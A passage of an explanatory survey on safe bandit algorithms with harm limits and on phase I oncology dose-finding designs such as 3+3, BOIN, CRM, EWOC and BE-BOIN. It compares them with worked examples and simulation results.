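With a million rounds and κ = 0.001, the largest safe level is 0.4995 for the steeper slope and 0.5005 for the shallower one. If the noise has standard deviation 1, a searcher can't reliably tell the two slopes apart even after a million readings near these levels. Over all the rounds, a searcher who always plays 0.5 loses about 500 in reward if the slope is shallow and exceeds the limit by a total of 250 if it is steep. Playing higher increases the total violation in the steep case, and playing lower increases the lost reward in the shallow case. The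 same argument with κ = 1/√T shows that, over T rounds, at least one of the two totals must be at least of order √T.

The difficulty comes only from having to locate the boundary ever more precisely. The two extremes are easy to rule out, since level 0 earns nothing and level 1 has about twice the allowed harm. If the searcher knew the slope, log² T would be enough.

The barrier therefore disappears when precision isn't needed. If excesses up to ε don't count, DOSS's violations fall to about d²·log² T/ε. DOSS doesn't need ε as an input, so the guarantee holds for every tolerance at once. Both totals are also of order log² T if the number of actions is finite, as with a fixed dose grid. However, this bound gets worse when a level's harm is very close to the limit.

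#### How DOSS performed

Gangrade and colleagues ran 30 simulations of 10,000 rounds each on a problem with two adjustable quantities and one unknown limit. Average regret was essentially zero, though it reached about 100 in a few runs. DOSS considered the wrong limits in far less than 1% of rounds, and violations larger than 0.05 had almost stopped by round 5,000.

The main practical obstacle is computation. Even a simplified version of DOSS has to solve (2d)^(U+1) optimization problems in every round, where U is the number of unknown limits. With 10 drugs and 5 unknown limits, that is 64 million problems per round.

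### Replacing confidence bounds with random noise

Thompson sampling makes the computation much easier. It adds random noise to the estimated weights, with more noise where the estimates are less certain, and then finds the best action for the altered weights. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* does this with the weights for both reward and harm. When the basic restrictions on the actions are also linear, finding the best action for each draw of the noise is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

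The noise must sometimes make the best safe action look attractive, or the algorithm might never try it. With separate noise for each limit, a draw could make the action look rewarding but unsafe. The method therefore adds a single random vector to the reward weights and subtracts the same vector from every set of harm weights, so a draw that makes an action look more rewarding also makes it look safer.

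Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, calculate that with normal noise, each draw has at least a 16% chance of favouring the best safe action in this way, however many limits there are. If reward and five limits each needed a separate lucky draw, the worst-case chance would be about one in 60,000.

The method has three versions. S-COLTS starts from a known safe action and scales each candidate back towards it. E-COLTS requires only that some action is safe with some margin, and it occasionally explores at random. R-COLTS requires only that a safe action exists. It makes several draws per round and uses the one with the highest predicted reward.

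The following table compares the bounds, leaving out logarithmic factors other than those for DOSS:

| Algorithm | What it needs | Regret | Total violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe-LUCB | small set of safe actions | T^(2/3), or √T if the best action has known room | 0 |
| ROFUL | harmless zero action | d√T/γ | 0 |
| S-COLTS | known safe action with room | (1 + gap/s)·√(d³T) | 0 |
| E-COLTS | some action with room | (1 + gap/s)·√(d³T), for the best such action | √(d³T) |
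| R-COLTS | existence of a safe action | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |
| DOSS | existence of a safe action | d²·log² T | d√T |

The easier computation makes the bound larger by a factor of √d, because a random vector with d entries has a typical length of about √d. With 10 drugs, that factor is about three. R-COLTS also loses the low regret of DOSS, at least in its proved bound.

### Measuring the seed's spare room first

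Knowing that a seed is safe doesn't tell the searcher how much room it has. If the algorithm assumed too much, its first mixtures could be unsafe. S-COLTS therefore plays the seed repeatedly until it knows the spare room to within a factor of two. With σ = 0.1, one limit, δ = 0.05 and readings that average out exactly, this takes:

| Spare room | Rounds at the seed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 18 |
| 0.03 | about 2,100 |
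| 0.003 | about 223,000 |

With a tenth of the spare room, the search spends roughly a hundred times as many rounds at the seed's lower reward. A better algorithm could not avoid this loss entirely. With spare room s, a searcher can only try changes that raise harm by about s, and distinguishing such a change from noise takes on the order of σ²/s² readings. For the setting of Pacchiano and colleagues, the known lower bound on regret is of order √T or 1/s², whichever is larger.

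#### A warm-up that can resume

Zhang and colleagues use a similar warm-up but check it again at every stage of the search. If the lower confidence bound on the seed's spare room is less than three times the uncertainty about the seed, the algorithm plays the seed. Otherwise it looks for an attractive candidate and moves from the seed towards it as far as a pessimistic harm test allows. The mixtures of seed and candidate that pass this test form one unbroken range, so the algorithm can find its end by bisection. The bisection uses only existing estimates, so it involves no trials and cannot harm anyone.

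They prove that the reward lost in each such round is at most (6 + 9·gap/s) times the remaining uncertainty about the action played. The warm-up matters here because it ensures the seed has enough certified room to balance a risky candidate.

In one application, the searcher can query a quantum simulation of the system, for example to tune the microwave pulse that reads out a quantum bit. A stronger pulse makes the reading clearer but can push the device into an unwanted energy state. With quantum queries, estimating an average to within ε takes about 1/ε queries instead of 1/ε², and regret grows only as a power of log T. With ordinary measured readings, the lower bound of order √T still applies, even if the searcher has a quantum computer.

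However, quantum queries don't eliminate the reward lost to a tight seed. Zhang and colleagues prove that a safe search can still lose on the order of the reward gap times 1/s, even if the searcher knows exactly how much room the seed has.

#### Looking for a better seed

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reduce the cost by replacing the seed early on. They study policies for a series of decisions, where rewards may change arbitrarily from one series to the next but average harm stays fixed. Let s be the spare room of the given policy, the baseline, and let S be the largest spare room that any policy has. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a policy with a lot of room and ignores reward:

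1. Estimate S optimistically, and select the policy that seems to have this much room.
2. Estimate that policy's room pessimistically.
3. Stop if the baseline's room or the pessimistic estimate is at least half of the optimistic estimate of S.
4. Otherwise run either the baseline or the selected policy, chosen at random with probabilities that keep expected harm within the limit. Update the estimates after each run of the selected policy.

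The formula for the seed's share of a mixture also gives the probability of running the baseline. If the limit is 0.4, the baseline's harm is 0.37 and the pessimistic estimate of the new policy's harm is 0.6, the algorithm runs the baseline 87% of the time.

The search takes about 1/(s·S) runs and ends with a policy that has at least half the largest possible room, which becomes the baseline for the remaining runs. Total regret is then of order √T/S + 1/(s·S), compared with √T/s for an algorithm that keeps the original baseline. With s = 0.01, S = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000 runs, these expressions come to 11,000 and 100,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

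Zuo and Stradi also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm without violations can do better in general. Part of the proof uses two rewarding actions, only one of which has a lot of room. Until the searcher learns which one, it can stay safe in both cases only by limiting these actions to a small share of runs, of order s/S. Each use provides information of order S², so information accumulates at about s·S per run, and learning which action is safer takes about 1/(s·S) runs.

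### Why nobody can identify the best policy exactly

For searchers who care only about the final recommendation, staying safe means running extra trials instead of losing reward. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) shows that the initial trials at reduced, safe levels add a separate term to the number of trials needed.

*Safely Optimal* (Das, Azize and Basu, ICML 2026) proves that identifying the best safe policy exactly is statistically unstable. For example, suppose treatment A has a reward of 1 and harm of 0.6, treatment B has no reward and harm of 0.2, and the limit on average harm is 0.4. The best policy gives A to exactly half of the patients and B to the rest. If A's harm is 0.61 instead, the best share for A is 48.8%. Any error in the estimated harm changes this share, so no finite number of noisy readings can establish it exactly.

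Das and colleagues therefore look for a policy that is safe and within ε of the best reward. They prove lower bounds on the number of trials this takes, with and without linear structure. Their method, PRUNE, reaches these bounds as the allowed failure probability approaches zero.

### Matching the guarantee to the harm

If exceeding the limit even once can cause permanent damage, as with a toxic dose or a robot that tips over, the search should allow no violations. It needs a safe seed, preferably one with a good reward or plenty of room below the limit, and its regret will be of order √T. It should also physically scale actions back instead of choosing at random between a safe action and a risky one. In the example with harms of 0.37 and 0.6, random choice keeps expected harm at 0.4, but 13% of runs may have an average harm of 0.6. That is acceptable when the harm can be spread over many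 runs, but not for a patient who receives the risky treatment.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, argue that many limits are less strict than they look. When a limit sets how far a heart-function score may fall, a slightly larger fall has almost the same effect on the patient. Limits on average harm already allow some bad outcomes, and raising the average slightly makes them only slightly more common. In such cases they recommend optimistic algorithms like DOSS, which gain a lot of reward for a small increase in harm.

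The argument is weaker for the first rounds. Before DOSS has any readings, it can rule out very little, so in the running example it would start near the top of the dial. Harm there is close to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, above the limit of 0.4. A total violation of order √T is small when averaged over a million rounds, but it can include several large excesses at the start. A searcher who can tolerate an excess of 0.01 but not one of 0.2 should first restrict DOSS to a range where large excesses are impossible, or use a cautious search until the confidence intervals are narrow.

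## How do drug trials find the highest tolerable dose with few patients?

Most trials treat patients in small groups, start at a low dose and raise it step by step until serious side effects become too common. With a few dozen patients, this gives only a rough answer. In recent simulations, good designs picked the right dose out of five a little more than half the time.

Doctors call a side effect a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) if it is severe enough to count against the dose. For cancer drugs, this usually means grade 3 or higher on a scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (death) (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024, *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*). Each patient either has a DLT or does not, so the average harm g(a) is the share of patients who would have one at dose a. The harm limit γ is a target DLT rate, and the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose that does not exceed this rate. The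 target is usually between 20% and 40% (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Robustness Assessment of Oncology Dose-Finding Trials Using the Modified Fragility Index*). Patients accept such high rates because many have advanced cancer and few other options.

Cancer trials that raise the dose in this way typically enrol 30 to 50 patients (Lee, 2026, *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*). A common rule of thumb is six patients per dose level, or 30 for a trial with five doses.

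### Why trials climb, and why large-sample proofs help little

Bisection would give the first patients the middle dose. If the true rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) there were 50%, a first group of three would have an 88% chance of at least one DLT, before anyone had taken a lower dose. Nobody has a reliable bound on how steeply a new drug's toxicity rises with dose, so doctors cannot calculate how far they can safely raise it. Instead, they start low and forbid skipping a dose level. In the trials that Li and colleagues reviewed, 96% started at the lowest dose. Starting low means that the first patients may get too little of the drug to benefit.

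Trials of this size are too small to certify a dose with high confidence. With a target of 30% and a 5% error probability, even the exact binomial calculation requires nine patients in a row without a DLT. A dose with a true rate of only 10% would pass that test 39% of the time. Distinguishing a rate of 25% from a limit of 30% takes about 740 patients by the half-width formula.

Threshold-bandit theory has the same difficulty, since its guarantees apply when the failure probability is very small and the number of trials is large. Drug trial designers therefore rely mostly on simulation. They invent a range of plausible toxicity curves, run a design thousands of times on each, and count how often it picks the right dose and how many simulated patients it overdoses.

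### The 3+3 design

The oldest common design needs no computer:

1. Treat three patients at the lowest dose.
2. If none has a DLT, move up one dose. If one does, treat three more at the same dose, and move up only if none of these has a DLT.
3. If two or more patients at a dose have a DLT, that dose is too high. Stop climbing and go back down one level.
4. Make sure that six patients have taken the lower dose. If at most one of them had a DLT, declare it the MTD. Otherwise go down again.

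The chance of climbing past a dose follows from these rules. It is the chance of no DLT in three patients, plus the chance of exactly one in the first three and none in the next three:

| True DLT rate | Chance of moving up |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

These probabilities change slowly with the true rate, so the design often stops too early or too late. Suppose the five doses have DLT rates of 1%, 12%, 30%, 41% and 55%, and the target is 30%. Working through every possible outcome shows that 3+3 picks the third dose, the right one, only 28% of the time. It picks a lower dose 62% of the time and a higher one 10% of the time.

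Part of the reason is that 3+3 has no adjustable target. It accepts a dose if at most one of six patients has a DLT, an observed rate of at most 17%, whatever rate the doctors are aiming for. It also stops early, using about 16 patients on average in this example, roughly half as many as the newer designs, so it would be less accurate even if its rules were better.

### BOIN

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which Suyu Liu and Ying Yuan published in 2015, keeps the simplicity of 3+3 but lets doctors choose the target. They specify two further rates, γ₁ for a dose that is clearly too low and γ₂ for one that is clearly too high. After each group of patients, or cohort, they divide the number of DLTs at the current dose by the number of patients who have taken it. They move up if this observed rate is at or below

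log((1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ)) / log(γ(1 − γ₁)/(γ₁(1 − γ)))

and move down if it is above

log((1 − γ)/(1 − γ₂)) / log(γ₂(1 − γ)/(γ(1 − γ₂))).

The dose stays the same when the observed rate is between the two boundaries. At the lower boundary, true rates of γ₁ and γ fit the data equally well, and at the upper boundary, γ and γ₂ do. If the three rates were equally likely beforehand, these boundaries minimise the chance of a wrong dosing decision.

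Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando (2025), in *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*, give the recommended choices as γ₁ = 0.6γ and γ₂ = 1.4γ. For a target of 0.30 these are 0.18 and 0.42, and the boundaries come to 0.236 and 0.359. Doctors can work out every decision before the trial begins:

| Patients at the dose | Move up if DLTs are at most | Move down if DLTs are at least |
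| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 36 | 8 | 13 |

The lower boundary stays 0.064 below the target however many patients have taken the dose. That margin is small when only a few patients have been treated. If the true DLT rate is 0.50, a cohort of three has no DLTs 12.5% of the time, and the next cohort then gets an even higher dose.

A separate rule removes doses that are probably too toxic. Barnett, George and colleagues (2024) describe it for trials of two drugs in *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs*. After each cohort, statisticians calculate the probability that the dose's true DLT rate is above the target, assuming at first that all rates are equally likely. If this probability reaches a set threshold, they drop the dose and all higher ones. With a target of 0.30 and a threshold of 95%, for example, they would drop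 a dose after three DLTs in three patients or four in six, but not after two in three.

At the end of the trial, BOIN chooses the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to the target, which may be slightly above it. Small samples can make a lower dose look more toxic than a higher one. When this happens, isotonic regression replaces the two rates with a weighted average. If two patients in six had DLTs at one dose and one in six at the next dose up, both doses would get an estimated rate of about 0.24.

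### One sequence of patients under both designs

Suppose a trial has four doses, a target of 0.30 and 24 places. The first four cohorts go as follows:

| Cohort | Dose | DLTs at this dose so far | 3+3 | BOIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 | up | up |
| 2 | 2 | 0 of 3 | up | up |
| 3 | 3 | 1 of 3 | stay | stay |
| 4 | 3 | 2 of 6 | stop and go down | stay |

The designs differ after the fourth cohort. Under 3+3, two DLTs rule out dose 3 permanently. Doctors treat three more patients at dose 2, and if at most one has a DLT, they declare dose 2 the MTD after 15 patients.

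Under BOIN, the observed rate of 0.333 lies between the boundaries, so the next cohort also gets dose 3. If nobody in it has a DLT, the rate falls to two in nine, or 0.222, and the next cohort gets dose 4. Suppose two of those three patients have DLTs. The last two cohorts then get dose 3, with one DLT in each. The trial ends with 4 DLTs among 15 patients at dose 3, a rate of 0.267, and BOIN selects that dose.

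Neither decision after the fourth cohort was clearly wrong. With two DLTs in six patients, the 95% confidence interval for the true DLT rate runs from about 4% to 78%. The 3+3 design makes a final decision on this weak evidence, while BOIN collects more but exposes more patients to a dose that may be too high. In this sequence, BOIN led to six DLTs and 3+3 to two or three.

### The continual reassessment method

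BOIN chooses the next dose using only the results at the current dose. The continual reassessment method (CRM), which John O'Quigley and colleagues introduced in 1990, uses results from all doses. It assumes a formula for the toxicity curve with one or two unknown numbers, re-estimates them after each cohort, and assigns the next patients to the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to the target.

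A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose doctors guess that the four doses cause DLTs in 5%, 15%, 30% and 45% of patients. The formula raises each guess to a power b. If b is 1, the guesses are right. If b is ½, the drug is more toxic than they thought, and if b is 2, it is less toxic. A real CRM allows a continuous range of values, but three are enough here:

| Curve | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Probability at the start | After 2 of 6 at dose 3 | After 2 of 9 at dose 3 |
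| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = ½ | 22% | 39% | 55% | 67% | 33% | 8% | 2% |
| b = 1 | 5% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 33% | 64% | 49% |
| b = 2 | 0.3% | 2% | 9% | 20% | 33% | 29% | 49% |

The last two columns use the patients from the sequence above, including the six without DLTs at doses 1 and 2. After two DLTs in six patients, the average over the three curves is 26% for dose 3 and 40% for dose 4. Dose 3 is closer to the target, so the trial stays there. After two DLTs in nine patients, the averages fall to 20% and 33%, and the trial moves up to dose 4. No patient had yet received dose 4, so the 33% estimate came entirely from the assumed formula.

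The formula makes good use of few patients if it is roughly right. If toxicity rises in some other way, results at low doses can lead to wrong estimates for high ones. Doctors also find the method hard to check because they cannot look up the next dose in a table. Li and colleagues report that many regard such designs as a black box.

### How overdose control adds a margin

The CRM aims for the target itself, so underestimating toxicity leads directly to an overdose. Escalation with overdose control (EWOC), from 1998, instead sets the next dose to the highest one whose probability of exceeding the MTD is at most a set limit, such as 25%.

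In the CRM example, dose 4 exceeds the MTD if b is ½ or 1. After two DLTs in nine patients, the probability of this is 51%, so EWOC with a 25% limit stays at dose 3 where the CRM and BOIN go up. If every further patient at dose 3 is free of DLTs, the rules allow dose 4 at these points:

| Rule | DLTs at dose 3 | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BOIN or CRM | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| EWOC, 25% limit | 2 of 15 | 13% |
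| EWOC, 5% limit | 2 of 21 | 10% |

The permitted probability therefore sets a safety margin. Lowering this probability means the observed rate must be further below the target before the dose can rise. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, unlike BOIN's fixed distance. If the MTD estimate is 50 mg and its uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mg, a 25% limit gives a dose of 43 mg and a 5% limit gives 34 mg. Once more data reduce the standard deviation to 5 mg, the doses rise to 47 mg and 42 mg.

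The permitted probability of an overdose, α, also determines how much more an overdose counts than an underdose. Lee explains that EWOC chooses the dose that minimises an expected loss, to which each unit above the MTD adds 1 − α and each unit below it adds α. An overdose therefore counts three times as much as an underdose of the same size when α is 25%, and 19 times as much when α is 5%.

A trial of the cancer drug AUY922, which Shi and colleagues describe, used a similar rule. At 40 mg/m², two of the first seven patients had DLTs. The doctors continued at that dose because their model estimated a less than 25% chance that its true DLT rate was above 33%. None of the next nine patients had a DLT, and the doctors raised the dose to 54 and then 70 mg/m², which became the recommended dose. Under 3+3, the two DLTs at 40 mg/m² would have stopped them from going higher.

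A 25% limit is much weaker than the confidence guarantees in earlier sections. It applies to one dose decision, not to the whole trial, and it holds only if the assumed curve and starting probabilities are reasonable.

### What simulations show

*BE-BOIN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most recent comparisons, for drugs whose side effects appear late. In 36 trials of targeted cancer drugs, 57% of severe side effects came after the first treatment cycle, so a trial that waits for every result takes years.

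The BE-BOIN design uses partial results from patients who are still under observation. A patient who has completed part of the observation period without a DLT counts as a fraction of a DLT. If the estimated DLT rate is 20% and the patient is halfway through, the fraction is ½ × 0.2/0.8, or 0.125. Doctors must still pause if fewer than 51% of the patients at the current dose have a final result. They also cannot raise the dose until every patient at that dose has completed at least a quarter of the observation period. Meanwhile, new patients can take lower doses that already look safe and have shown some benefit, which is called backfilling.

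The simulated trials had five doses, a target of 25% and 30 patients for the climb, plus any backfill patients. A second stage then gave the selected dose to 20 patients and the dose below it to another 20. Chen and colleagues ran each design 10,000 times on each of eight toxicity curves. These are the averages:

| Design | Correct MTD | Patients overdosed | All patients | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
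| BF-BOIN (backfills, waits for results) | 56.1% | 10.6 | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| BE-BOIN (backfills, does not wait) | 55.4% | 10.3 | 79.1 | 49.6 |
| TITE-BOIN (no backfill, does not wait) | 52.6% | 11.5 | 69.4 | 51.2 |
| BE-CRM (CRM with backfill, does not wait) | 52.0% | 14.2 | 79.1 | 48.4 |

All four designs have similar accuracy. BE-BOIN enrolls about ten more patients than TITE-BOIN but is less than three percentage points more accurate, because backfilling mostly adds patients at doses below the MTD. BE-BOIN mainly saves time, finishing 15 months earlier than BF-BOIN.

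The CRM version overdosed about four more patients per trial than BE-BOIN did. It raised doses more readily, which helped when the highest dose was the right one. In that case it chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 68% for BE-BOIN. On the other seven curves, it chose correctly 47% of the time on average, compared with 54% for BE-BOIN.

When these designs choose the wrong dose, it is usually off by one level, but often too high. In another test without late side effects, one curve had its MTD at the second of five doses. BE-BOIN chose that dose in 58% of runs, a higher dose in 34% and the lowest dose in 8%.

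None of these comparisons includes 3+3, but Li and colleagues summarise earlier simulations in which BOIN and similar designs clearly outperformed it, both in finding the MTD and in avoiding overdoses.

### What trials use in practice

The 3+3 design remains the standard despite its poor accuracy. Li and colleagues examined 256 cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022. Of the trials that raised the dose, 74% used 3+3, down from 88% in an earlier review. The share using designs based on a model of the toxicity curve had grown to about 10%. Barriers to wider use of these designs include a lack of time, money and statisticians.

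In 48% of the trials that raised the dose, the researchers never reached an MTD. This usually means the highest planned dose was still tolerable, so they learned only that the MTD is higher.

Even when a trial reports an MTD, one more patient might change it. Shi and colleagues measure this fragility by counting how many more patients at the chosen dose it would take to change the choice. For AUY922, it would have taken ten, all with DLTs. The result of a selumetinib trial in children was much more fragile. DLTs occurred in 2 of 12 patients at 20 mg/m², 1 of 6 at 25 and 2 of 6 at 30, and the researchers chose 25. Under BOIN, one more patient without a DLT at that dose would have moved the choice up to 30. At the observed DLT rate, the next patient had an 83% chance of not having a DLT.

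### Newer designs

Seno, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation*, treat the search as a problem of sorting doses into those above and below the target. They model toxicity with a Gaussian process, which avoids the CRM's fixed formula. Let p be the probability that a dose is within the target. The next cohort gets the dose with the highest value of

pʳ · min(p, 1 − p),

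where r sets the degree of caution. The second factor is largest for doses that are hardest to classify. With r = 0, a dose with p = 0.6 and a higher one with p = 0.4 both score 0.4. With r = 1, they score 0.24 and 0.16, so the lower dose wins. Doctors may not skip a level when they go up, and they may not use a dose with more than a 90% chance of exceeding the target.

This is less cautious than EWOC. With r = 1, a dose with a 50% chance of being too toxic gets the best possible score, but EWOC with a 25% limit would exclude it.

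In simulations with five doses, 36 patients and 20 toxicity curves, the level-set design with r = 1 chose the right dose most often on 16 curves. The CRM was best on the other four, where the MTD was at or near the top. BOIN was usually the least accurate, but also the least likely to recommend a dose above the MTD. Seno and colleagues thus disagree with Chen and colleagues about how BOIN and the CRM compare on accuracy, probably because they used different curves and versions of the designs. Both teams found that the CRM overdosed the most patients. Each found that its own design did well, so independent comparisons would be useful.

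Seno and colleagues prove that a version of their search stops and classifies doses correctly to within a chosen tolerance. But for a tolerance of 0.05 and a noise constant of 1, the bound is more than 4,600 patients.

#### Using a toxicity score

Lee's method uses a numerical toxicity score instead of a yes-or-no outcome. A DLT is a score above a set threshold, so a score just below the threshold is still a warning. The model adds up 200 step functions, called trees, that never decrease as the dose increases, so the toxicity curve can take almost any rising shape. EWOC with a 5% limit then selects the dose.

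Lee simulated trials with 45 patients, an MTD of 50 and a permitted DLT rate of 10%. The table gives the average number of DLTs per trial and the average error in the final dose for two simpler models and the rising trees:

| True curve | Straight line | Power curve | Rising trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 0.3 DLTs, 1% error | 0.2 DLTs, 2% error | 0.1 DLTs, 3% error |
| Straight pieces with different slopes | 3.9 DLTs, 10% error | 3.9 DLTs, 10% error | 2.0 DLTs, 3% error |
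| Square root | 0 DLTs, 20% error | 0.1 DLTs, 7% error | 0.1 DLTs, 9% error |
| Exponential | 5.7 DLTs, 10% error | 4.0 DLTs, 2% error | 2.2 DLTs, 1% error |

A simple model does best when its curve has the right shape, but the trees do only slightly worse then. The trees help most when toxicity suddenly starts to rise more steeply with dose.

The errors would probably be larger in a real trial, because the scores here were very precise, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 around a DLT threshold of 3. A further rule limited each increase to 3.5 units, so a trial starting from 6 could not go above 55. The errors of exactly 10% come from trials that reached this ceiling. The same rule can also cause errors by keeping the dose too low. With 30 patients, the dose could not have risen above 37.5, which is 25% too low, whatever the model had learned.

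Lee also proves that the estimate approaches the true MTD as data accumulate, but only if the trial keeps returning to every part of the dose range. The simulated trials never lowered the dose, so the proof does not apply to them.

#### Bandit designs

Bandit designs also account for benefit. In 2020 Cong Shen and colleagues proposed one that aims to maximize the total benefit to patients in the trial while keeping toxicity within a limit with high probability. The problem is close to the safe bandit problems in earlier sections, but with far fewer rounds.

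*Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the toxicity limit with a trade-off between efficacy and safety. Its method, for later trials that compare several doses, uses Thompson sampling and makes separate random draws for each dose's efficacy and safety. It favours the dose with the highest weighted total, w × efficacy + (1 − w) × safety, taking each patient's characteristics into account. Because a large enough benefit can outweigh any amount of harm, the method suits side effects that doctors are willing to trade against benefit, but not a strict toxicity limit.

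### Is the highest tolerable dose the right goal?

For many newer cancer drugs, efficacy levels off below the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), so patients don't need a dose that high. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this case in *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), its guidance for companies developing such drugs.

Patients may also take these drugs for months or years, while trials typically count DLTs only in the first 21 or 28 days. Mild diarrhoea does not count as a DLT, but if it lasts for months it can make a patient stop taking a drug that works. A trial can therefore find the MTD correctly and still recommend a dose that many patients cannot keep taking.

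The FDA recommends comparing several doses before approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. The comparison should cover how well the drug works, how often patients interrupt or reduce treatment, and milder side effects that persist. It doesn't have to prove statistically that one dose is better. With 20 patients per dose and response rates near 50%, the difference in response rates between two doses has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a trial this size could detect only large differences. The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA can put a trial on hold if a company doesn't adequately justify its doses.

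The second stage of the BE-BOIN simulations follows this approach. It scores each patient's outcome as 100 for a benefit without a DLT, 60 for a benefit with one, 40 for neither and 0 for a DLT without benefit. A dose that helps 50% of patients and causes DLTs in 25% has an average score of 60. A lower dose that helps 45% and causes DLTs in 10% scores 63, so it is the better choice.

BE-BOIN found the best dose 64% of the time on average on the six curves where that dose was the MTD or one level below it. On the two curves where the best dose was two levels below the MTD, the rates were 11% and 22%. The second stage tests only the selected MTD and the dose beneath it, so on those two curves the trial can find the best dose only if the first stage sets the MTD too low. A company that expects benefit to level off early should include lower doses in the comparison.

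The search for a tolerable dose remains useful because it sets an upper limit on the doses worth comparing. The FDA is still revising its advice on these first trials. Its November 2026 draft guidance, *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors*, is open for comment until January 11, 2027.
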